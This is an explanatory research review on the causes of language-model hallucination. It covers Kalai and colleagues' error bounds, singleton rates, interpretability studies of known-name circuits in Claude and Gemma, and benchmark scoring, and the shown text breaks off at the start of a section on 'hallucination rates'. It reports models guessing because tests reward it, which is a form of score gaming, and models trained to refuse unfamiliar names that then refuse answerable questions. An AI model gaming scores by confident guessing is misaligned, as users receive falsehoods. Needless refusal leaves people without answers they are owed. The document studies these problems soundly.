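These results call for some caution because an AI model did nearly all of the reading and classification, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. A comparison of two further models also did not show that a model trained on the uncorrected laws preferred the errors. Still, the labels have a large effect, which is easy to understand because a model cannot determine from two plausible sentences which one a government has withdrawn.

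Gracia recommends storing a link to the correction or retraction notice with each document in a training collection, so that developers can replace the document, remove it or add a label. Replacing or removing the document keeps the error out of the next model. Gracia tested labels only in prompts, so it is not known whether a model would learn to discount a false statement that was labelled as withdrawn in its training data.

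## False answers about birthdays after error-free training

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and their paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three assistants, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles and placed the work at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007, respectively. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, and he completed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

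False text is an unlikely cause of the wrong birthdays. A web page with a wrong date would probably have led DeepSeek-V3 to the same date each time, much as the pages about bixonimania led several chatbots to the same invented disease. The researchers argue that pretraining causes such errors even when every sentence in the corpus is true. They released the argument as a preprint in September 2025, and Kalai and colleagues published a version of it in *Nature* in April 2026. (The same paper blames the scoring of tests for the survival of these errors after post-training.)

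The proof can't cover every possible model, because some make no errors, such as a model that always answers "I don't know" or one that repeats random documents from an error-free corpus. Both are bad at matching the probabilities of text in general, which is the task of pretraining. A model that matched these probabilities perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of training data.

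### The "Is it valid?" problem

Kalai and colleagues compare producing an answer with a simpler task, called Is-It-Valid, of judging whether a given answer is valid. Half of the test items are questions with valid answers, drawn from the error-free training distribution. The other half pair a question with a wrong answer, picked at random from all the plausible wrong ones. A birthday question has 364 plausible wrong answers, ignoring 29 February.

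Any language model can do this task without further training, because it already gives a probability to every answer. The classifier accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of plausible wrong answers, which is 1/364 for birthdays. If that number varies between questions, the smallest is used. A model that has learned Albert Einstein's birthday gives nearly all of the probability to 14 March, so the classifier accepts that date and rejects the rest. For a person missing from the training data, the model's probabilities contain no information about which date is right.

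The main theorem connects the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>IIV</sub> − max |*V*<sub>c</sub>| / min |*E*<sub>c</sub>| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model answers wrongly, if people ask each question as often as it comes up in the training data. The misclassification rate, err<sub>IIV</sub>, is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. For a question *c*, *V*<sub>c</sub> is the set of valid answers and *E*<sub>c</sub> the set of plausible wrong ones, and bars give the size of a set. The first correction is the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of plausible wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so this term is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

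The second correction, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and the share of the training distribution those answers make up.

### Why errors are at least double

The proof treats answers above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the wrong answers it accepts. When asked for a person's birthday, the model gives each of these wrong dates with a probability of more than 1/364. Each date makes up only 1/728 of the test items about that person, because half the items are wrong and they are spread evenly over 364 dates. The model therefore produces each of these falsehoods at least twice as often as the classifier makes a mistake on it.

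Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid answers that the classifier rejects. Suppose these make up 30% of the training distribution. Only half of the test items come from that distribution, so the rejected answers are 15% of the test, and doubling this misclassification rate gives 30%. The model must also give answers below the threshold a total probability within δ of 30%. Valid answers can account for at most 2/364 of the model's probability below the threshold, because each question has only two valid answers and each answer below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/364. The rest, at least 30% − 2/364 − δ, goes to wrong answers.

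The theorem's bound is nearly exact for a model that has no information about a person and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Every date falls just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects everything and gets the valid half of the test wrong. If the training text always gives a date, err<sub>IIV</sub> is 1/2 and δ is 0. The lower bound on the error rate is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

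A model that gives one wrong date with complete certainty is always wrong, but its δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. When δ is large, the model can still make errors even though the bound no longer guarantees them.

δ is likely to be small after pretraining. Suppose the answers above the threshold make up 80% of the training distribution but get only 70% of the model's probability. Slightly raising the probabilities of all these answers, and lowering those of the rest, would reduce the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which this adjustment changes the loss is exactly δ. If training has reached a point where no small adjustment would reduce the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make this one, δ must be close to zero.

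### Facts that appear once

To get a number out of the theorem, one has to know how often the classifier fails. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the singleton rate provides an estimate. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples:

sr = |*S*| / *N*

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used it to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something not yet seen. Suppose a corpus has ten birthday statements, of which four are about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three private individuals. The singleton rate is 3/10, so the next statement has an estimated 30% chance of being about somebody new. This works because if we set aside one of the ten statements at random, there is a 30% chance that the other nine don't mention the same person, and a new statement is in almost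 the same position as the one set aside.

The training data contain no information about an absent person's birthday. One could therefore draw the correct date by lot after training had finished, and the model would be no different. On these questions the classifier does no better on average than a coin toss. The misclassification rate is then at least about half the share of unseen questions, and doubling it gives back the whole share. With allowances for chance, the preprint's bound is

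err ≥ sr − 2 / min |*E*<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. These are the results for a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates:

| Training examples (*N*) | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
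| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

With 100 million examples, a δ of 5 points would lower the guaranteed error rate from 18% to 13%. With one million examples, the same δ would lower it to less than 3%. *N* counts questions with their answers, which are much scarcer than tokens, and few corpora can contain 100 million birthdays. Adding other arbitrary facts raises *N*, but it can also raise the other correction. If even one question has only one plausible wrong answer, that correction is 2, and the bound falls below zero.

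The bound can't be much higher in general. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer in its training data, abstains on unseen questions as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses at random. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, this learner's error rate is at most about 20.1%. Kalai and Vempala made the same point in an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), about a version of the theorem without prompts or abstentions.

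The singleton rate is a share of the training examples, which can be very different from the share of people who are singletons. If 800 of 1,000 birthday statements concern ten celebrities and the other 200 concern one person each, the singleton rate is 20%, but 200 of the 210 people are singletons. The error rate is also calculated as if users' questions were about celebrities as often as the training examples are. Users who mostly ask about obscure people should expect more errors than the bound suggests.

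### Counting letters

The second cause of errors is a model that cannot represent the task well. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, an older type of program that predicts each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model must make the same prediction for each.

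For questions with exactly one right answer among *C* choices, the researchers prove that

err ≥ 2 (1 − 1/*C*) · opt(*G*)

where opt(*G*) is the lowest misclassification rate that any classifier built from this type of model can reach. A trigram model can't do better than 1/2 on the two sentences, and *C* is 2, so it gets at least half of them wrong. More training text would not help. This version of the theorem has no calibration term, so it also applies to badly calibrated models.

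Letter counting is a modern example of a task where models make errors even though the answer is not an arbitrary fact like a birthday. The number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" follows from the spelling, but DeepSeek-V3, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly at counting them, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1 got the right answer, which suggests that V3 was the wrong kind of model for the task, assuming that the two had similar training data.

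The comparison is not entirely fair to V3. The prompt asked for just the number "with no commentary", so V3 could not spell out the word first, whereas R1 writes its reasoning before it answers. The researchers also mention that questions about letters may be rare in training data, but they consider this possible cause less important. Writing out the steps is enough to count letters, but a model cannot use reasoning to find a birthday it has never encountered.

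### Models that abstain

The birthday bound is informative only when δ is small, so it is mainly useful for pretrained models. GPT-4 became less calibrated during reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this. But OpenAI measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, and δ could be larger for open questions such as birthdays. A developer could check this by comparing how often real training examples and the model's own output exceed the threshold.

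A model that always answers "I don't know" where the training text gives a date has a δ of 1, so the bound does not apply to it. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful exception, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer questions in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and calculations such as "3 + 8". It responds "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

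Such a program is only useful for the questions in its database. A general assistant has to determine for itself which questions it can answer, and mistakes can lead it to give false answers or refuse questions it could have answered. When Wang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions about unfamiliar people, the models also refused many questions about familiar ones.

### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

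Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the best-known argument for inevitability in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They assume a "ground truth" function *f* that assigns one correct output to every possible input. They say a model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, its output differs from that of *f* on at least one input.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues list all the models, including every stage of their training, and all the possible inputs. They then define *f* so that its output for the first input differs from the first model's, its output for the second input differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. They also show that if *f* differs from the first *i* models on input number *i*, for every *i*, then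 each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is valid, but it has little to do with Kalai's birthday, because its *f* is constructed only to contradict the models and has no connection to any real subject. The definition of hallucination is also much broader than the usual one. Each input has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless *f* happens to give that response, though most people would not call it one. A model can therefore avoid hallucinating by abstaining under the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, but not under that of Xu and colleagues.

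Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, raise a different objection. They accept that every model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but point out that those inputs may almost never occur. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, and hardly anyone will ask one. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, even where the result of Xu and colleagues holds.

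This reply weakens the case that false answers are inevitable more than it helps developers. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of the truth, so a learner presumably needs data on nearly everything people are likely to ask. Training data that mentions a birthday once or not at all doesn't meet that need.

### Breadth against validity

Other researchers have asked what a model gives up by avoiding errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, describe a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan about a learner that sees only valid examples from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. Earlier work had shown that such a learner cannot in general identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which everything new it produces is valid.

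A learner that avoids invalid outputs can miss many valid ones. Suppose the examples so far are 4, 8 and 16, and the language could be the powers of two, the multiples of four or the even numbers. A learner that produces only numbers valid in all three cases can continue with 32 and 64, but it will never produce 12, even if the language is the multiples of four. A learner that does produce 12 is wrong if the language is the powers of two.

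Kalai and colleagues summarise this work and a 2025 paper by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. This is compatible with the claim that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model that abstains on hard questions gives up some of that range.

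Das and Srivastava show that a model cannot avoid falsehoods by being badly calibrated. They use Kalai and Vempala's original framework, in which a model produces statements without a prompt, and say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Suppose there are at most *K* true statements and *U* statements that the model has not seen. Then, with probability at least 1 − *K*/*U*, a model that innovates has a nonzero chance of producing a falsehood. With 1,000 truths among a million unseen statements, that probability is at least 99.9%, whether or not the model is calibrated. Most of the unseen statements are false, so even if the model concentrates its probability on one of them, that one is almost certainly false.

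The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but wrong for sums, because a model that has learned addition can correctly answer sums it has never seen. The framework also counts as a hallucination any statement that the source of the corpus would never contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, that would include true statements missing from Wikipedia.

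### Tests of the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier theorem by varying the share of singletons (also called monofacts) in the training data. They started with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements about films and then produced 10,000 of its own. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. As singletons rose from 0% to 100% of the training data, false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% of the models' output.

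The direction matches the theorem's prediction. An error rate of half the singleton rate is also consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of singletons. A bigram model chooses the year after seeing only the genre, so it can easily attach one film's year to another. Some of its errors must come from this limitation, as with the trigram model and "her mind". Because the number of statements was fixed, data with fewer singletons also contained fewer different films for the model to confuse.

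Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. To make T5-small miscalibrated, the researchers also repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of its training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, and the model remained about as accurate when asked for specific facts. Without the repetition, that accuracy would have kept improving slowly.

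This result strongly supports a connection between calibration and hallucination, but the remedy is unreliable. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current assistants, late repetition increased hallucinations, early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%, and doing both had little effect. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts too often. The study appeared in *PNAS* in February 2026. Its listed reviewers are "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". These match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, who appear to have reviewed this test of their own theorem.

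### Unseen statements that turn out to be true

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) question whether singletons are purely a bad sign. They point out that a scientific discovery is also a statement missing from the training data. If all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, a model could almost never make a discovery. They therefore separate a small "frontier" of plausible candidates from the many arbitrary falsehoods. If the model's proposals from the frontier have an average probability γ (gamma) of being true, the ratio of expected discoveries to expected hallucinations among them is γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.2, the model makes an average of four false proposals for every discovery.

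To test this, the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, two open models, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training formulas came from a November 2024 version of a database, and the test formulas were first added to it by September 2025, after both models' training data ended. The more singletons the training data contained, the more of the new formulas the models found. The same happened when the models had to find changes to a DNA sequence that would produce a given level of gene activity.

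In another test on gpt-oss-20b, with unseen formulas from the 2024 database, discoveries and hallucinations both increased with the share of singletons. The gain in discoveries persisted when every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of chemical elements, so variety alone doesn't explain it. The gain disappeared when the researchers ran the second stage of training three or five times instead of once, which made calibration worse in the sets with many singletons.

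Uzunoglu and colleagues defined singletons slightly differently from the theorem. They counted a material as a singleton if its combination of elements appeared once, so water and hydrogen peroxide, both made of hydrogen and oxygen, would count as two appearances of the same combination. A model can also use the rules of chemistry to make a good guess about an unseen material, but there are no such rules for birthdays, so a model that guesses them will be wrong 364 times in 365.

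## How one model decides whether it knows a name

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, answers a question or abstains. They found that the model declines to answer by default, but familiar names suppress this default. If the name is familiar but the answer isn't, the model may confidently state a falsehood.

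### Features and interventions

While a model processes a token, its internal state is a list of numbers, often thousands long. A feature is a direction in the space of these numbers that stands for a concept, such as a particular person or a type of question. The further the state extends in that direction, the more active the feature is. Suppose a toy model's state has only two numbers, (2, 1), and a feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The feature's activity is then 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8, or 2.

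Researchers guess what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active. That only establishes a correlation, so they then change the feature's activity and see how the output changes. The simplest way is to add a multiple of the direction to the state:

new state = old state + α × direction

In the toy model, setting α to 3 changes the state to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the feature's activity from 2 to 5. A negative α turns the feature down. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude was about to write a line of verse ending in "rabbit", to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers turned down the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

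A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit to study. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of Claude's neurons. For a given prompt, their software can draw a graph showing which active features strengthen or weaken others. The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested hypotheses drawn from it by intervening on Claude itself.

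### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Batkin is an invented name, but such sentences usually end with a sport in the training data, so the model guessed one. When a user asked Claude, acting as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

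In the second case, features related to sport still pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are active on text in which an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information. They receive input directly from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the researchers describe declining as the default. "Unknown name" features strengthened the "can't answer" features further. The "unknown name" features also seem to become active whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them.

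When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. This was hard to discover because the graphs normally include only active features, and the important ones here were inactive. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown names and looking for features active in at least one of the two.

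The model treats every name as unknown by default and makes exceptions for familiar ones, probably because this is easier than the reverse. A model can learn features for people who appear often in its training data, but it can't learn a separate feature for every person it has never encountered.

If this account is right, turning up the "known answer" features should make the model answer the question about Batkin. It did answer, naming what looked like a random sport, in some cases chess. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the model answered chess "quite consistently". The intervention removed what had kept the model from guessing, without giving it any information about Batkin.

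Other interventions worked less well. Turning down the "known answer" features for Jordan sometimes made the model respond with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", perhaps because the prompt allowed only one word. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make it decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take these results as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

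### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

The same circuit may explain an error that the model made without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper in his field that he did not co-write. The model said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

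None of the "known answer" features was active for Batson, and turning them up made the model invent an answer. For Karpathy, several were active from the start, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model could not name one of Karpathy's papers, but recognising his name was apparently enough to suppress its default of declining to answer, and it gave a title that was plausible for a researcher in his field. When the researchers turned the "known answer" features down far enough, the model declined to name a paper.

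Anthropic's summary says such errors occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit this example, because the wrong answer depended on Karpathy's field. It looks more like the association errors that Cheang and colleagues found to be more common for famous subjects. That pattern would be expected if a familiar name suppresses the default. But Lindsey and colleagues traced only one natural error of this kind, so it isn't clear how many others have the same cause.

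They also leave open how much self-knowledge the circuit involves. The model may just be using a name's familiarity to guess whether it is likely to have the answer.

### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their published examples from the successes, and even for these they explain only a small part of what the model does.

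The replacement model is also an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely token matched the original's in 50% of cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms, and the two models may still reach the same output in different ways. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why information moves from one token to another.

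Other groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models. In a joint report with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that this work reproduced many of the original findings, but their examples do not include the known-name circuit. They list finding important suppressive connections as an open problem, and the explanation of the Jordan answer depends on such connections.

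### Earlier evidence from Gemma

The best independent evidence for a known-name signal is older than the Claude study. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that approximates each internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

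state ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *a* is its activity (zero for most features), and *b* is a constant.

Across all four subjects, some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones. One unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men". When the researchers turned it up, Gemma 2 2B refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up a known-name feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

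Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, but the features also affected refusals in the chat version. Apparently, pretraining produced a familiarity signal that post-training then connected to refusal.

### Does the model use the features it responds to?

In their interventions, Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the model's internal state at that point. Che and Li (2026) argue in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that adding a vector this large may change the output by routes the model doesn't normally use.

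They first repeated the original intervention on Gemma 2 2B, which raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the extreme value the original intervention produced raised abstention by 12 points.

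In a second test, they paired questions about known and unknown names and copied internal values from one to the other. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown names. If a feature were responsible for this gap, copying its value from an unknown name into the question about a known one should reproduce the gap, and copying in the other direction should remove it. Che and Li also copied a broader signal, the direction of the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown names. These are the shares of the gap that each copy reproduced or removed:

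| Copied value | Model | Gap reproduced | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Gemma was tested on 148 pairs of questions, so 12% of the gap is about five questions. None of the results for the two single features was clearly different from zero. The average difference had a larger effect, so familiarity seems to influence abstention, but no single feature accounts for much of that influence. In Llama, copying the signal was nearly enough to cause abstention, yet removing it made little difference. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

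The same doubt applies to the Claude interventions because they also needed unusually high strengths, although Che and Li did not test Claude, and Lindsey and colleagues intervened on groups of features rather than single ones. The Claude interventions show that the features can control whether the model answers, but not that the model normally relies on them.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also found a gap between detecting an unknown name and declining to answer. A linear probe on Gemma 2 2B distinguished real names from invented ones, such as "Norlandia", without error. But a direction that separated real from invented names was about 83° from the direction used to produce refusals, and 90° would mean the directions were unrelated. The researchers built both directions from hand-picked opening words, such as "Unfortunately", so the exact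 angle depends on their choices. A direction computed from the model's internal activity was also nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, and pushing the model along it led to more invented answers.

### Larger and newer models

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper by Vicentino, reports a similar familiarity signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much larger reasoning model. The best single feature distinguished known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, but changing that feature alone did not improve the model's decisions about when to decline. Switching off 200 features made its answers about known names worse, with wrong answers rising from 62% to 77% and right answers falling from 8% to zero. This result is hard to interpret because the model was right only 8% of the time before the change, so it hardly seems to have known the names.

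Declining may not be the default in every assistant. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode switched off. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events named a year. It declined none of the obscure questions about earlier events and got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger won). The date in the question seems to have triggered the refusals, rather than any sign that the model lacked the answer.

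Kazei also pushed this model towards declining to answer. Most wrong answers then began like refusals, but only about a third of those became real refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its internal state, worked equally well. Pushing the model the other way turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact, so this push seems to have changed whether the model tried to answer, not what it knew.

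Kazei found no distinct feature for making things up in Qwen3-1.7B. False answers looked like ordinary attempts to answer without the fact, as if the model answered by default. Post-training may explain the difference from Claude, which also guessed a sport for Batkin when it was only continuing text.

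## Test scores that reward guessing

If post-training taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline the question about Michael Batkin, more post-training could presumably remove many of the falsehoods that remain after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues explain in the second half of their *Nature* paper why developers may hesitate to do this. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by test scores, and most tests give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer.

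### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, guessing scores about 100 points and produces about 900 falsehoods, while abstaining scores nothing. Guessing still scores higher on average at much worse odds, such as a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right.

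The usual remedy is to subtract *L* points for a wrong answer and give zero for abstaining. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

The result is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, a test designer sets *t* equal to *L*/(1 + *L*) and solves for the penalty:

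*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. With a penalty of 1 point, the thousand guesses above would score about 100 − 900, or −800 points. A penalty of one ninth of a point would be enough to bring their expected score to zero.

A test can create the same incentive by giving *t* points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

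### What popular benchmarks give for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. Nine gave no credit, or virtually none, for declining to answer. The nine included SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair response with some factual errors could score 5 or 6.

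Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which is different from hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, would have a calibration error of zero.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. But Google and OpenAI have used several of these tests to present new models, so the tests' scoring rules probably matter more than one would expect from only ten of them.

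### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Wang and colleagues also used, shows how an accuracy score can favour the less careful model. Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 questions to two small OpenAI reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They then repeated the test with an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. These are the results in per cent:

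| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's earlier figures, which Kalai and colleagues reported in September 2025, had the same pattern. The newer model was right 22% of the time and wrong 26% of the time, compared with 24% and 75% for o4-mini.

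The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer another 61.7% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed equally accurate, about 9% of the extra guesses were right, close to the 10% chance in the earlier example. Abstaining on these questions had been sensible, but it lost GPT-5-mini the lead in accuracy.

### Hidden and stated penalties

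Kalai and colleagues next tested whether the scoring rule affects how useful a method for reducing hallucinations appears to be. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since overtaken by newer models. The method was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The software used the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

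In one version of the experiment, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, it also stated how many points the model would get for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. The first two result columns below show percentages of all questions when the scoring rule was hidden. The figures for wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores. The last two columns show scores per 100 questions when the rule was stated.

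| Model | Consistency check | Right, rule hidden | Wrong, rule hidden | Score, no penalty stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71 | 28 | 71 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 61 | 9 | 73 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 49 | 44 | 50 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 42 | 14 | 51 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 49 | 47 | 49 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 36 | 15 | 51 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37 | 30 | 46 | 14 |
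| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 34 | 20 | 47 | 17 |

With the rule hidden, the check removed a third to two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score.

In the condition without a penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The gains of one or two points there come from the second attempt, since abstaining cannot raise a model's accuracy.

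The check also raised Gemini's score, from 43 to 52, when the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer without telling the models. If the penalty is stated, a model can adapt to it. Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, a model scores below zero when fewer than 75% of the answers it gives are right. The models had been told, in effect, to answer only when they were more than 75% sure. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The check raised their scores at these penalties too.

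The experiment compares two ways of using a finished model. Nobody trained a model with stated penalties, so it is still only a reasonable guess that changing the main benchmarks would lead developers to build models that hallucinate less.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Some testers already penalise guessing. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a new test, it argued that scoring without penalties encourages models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

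The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

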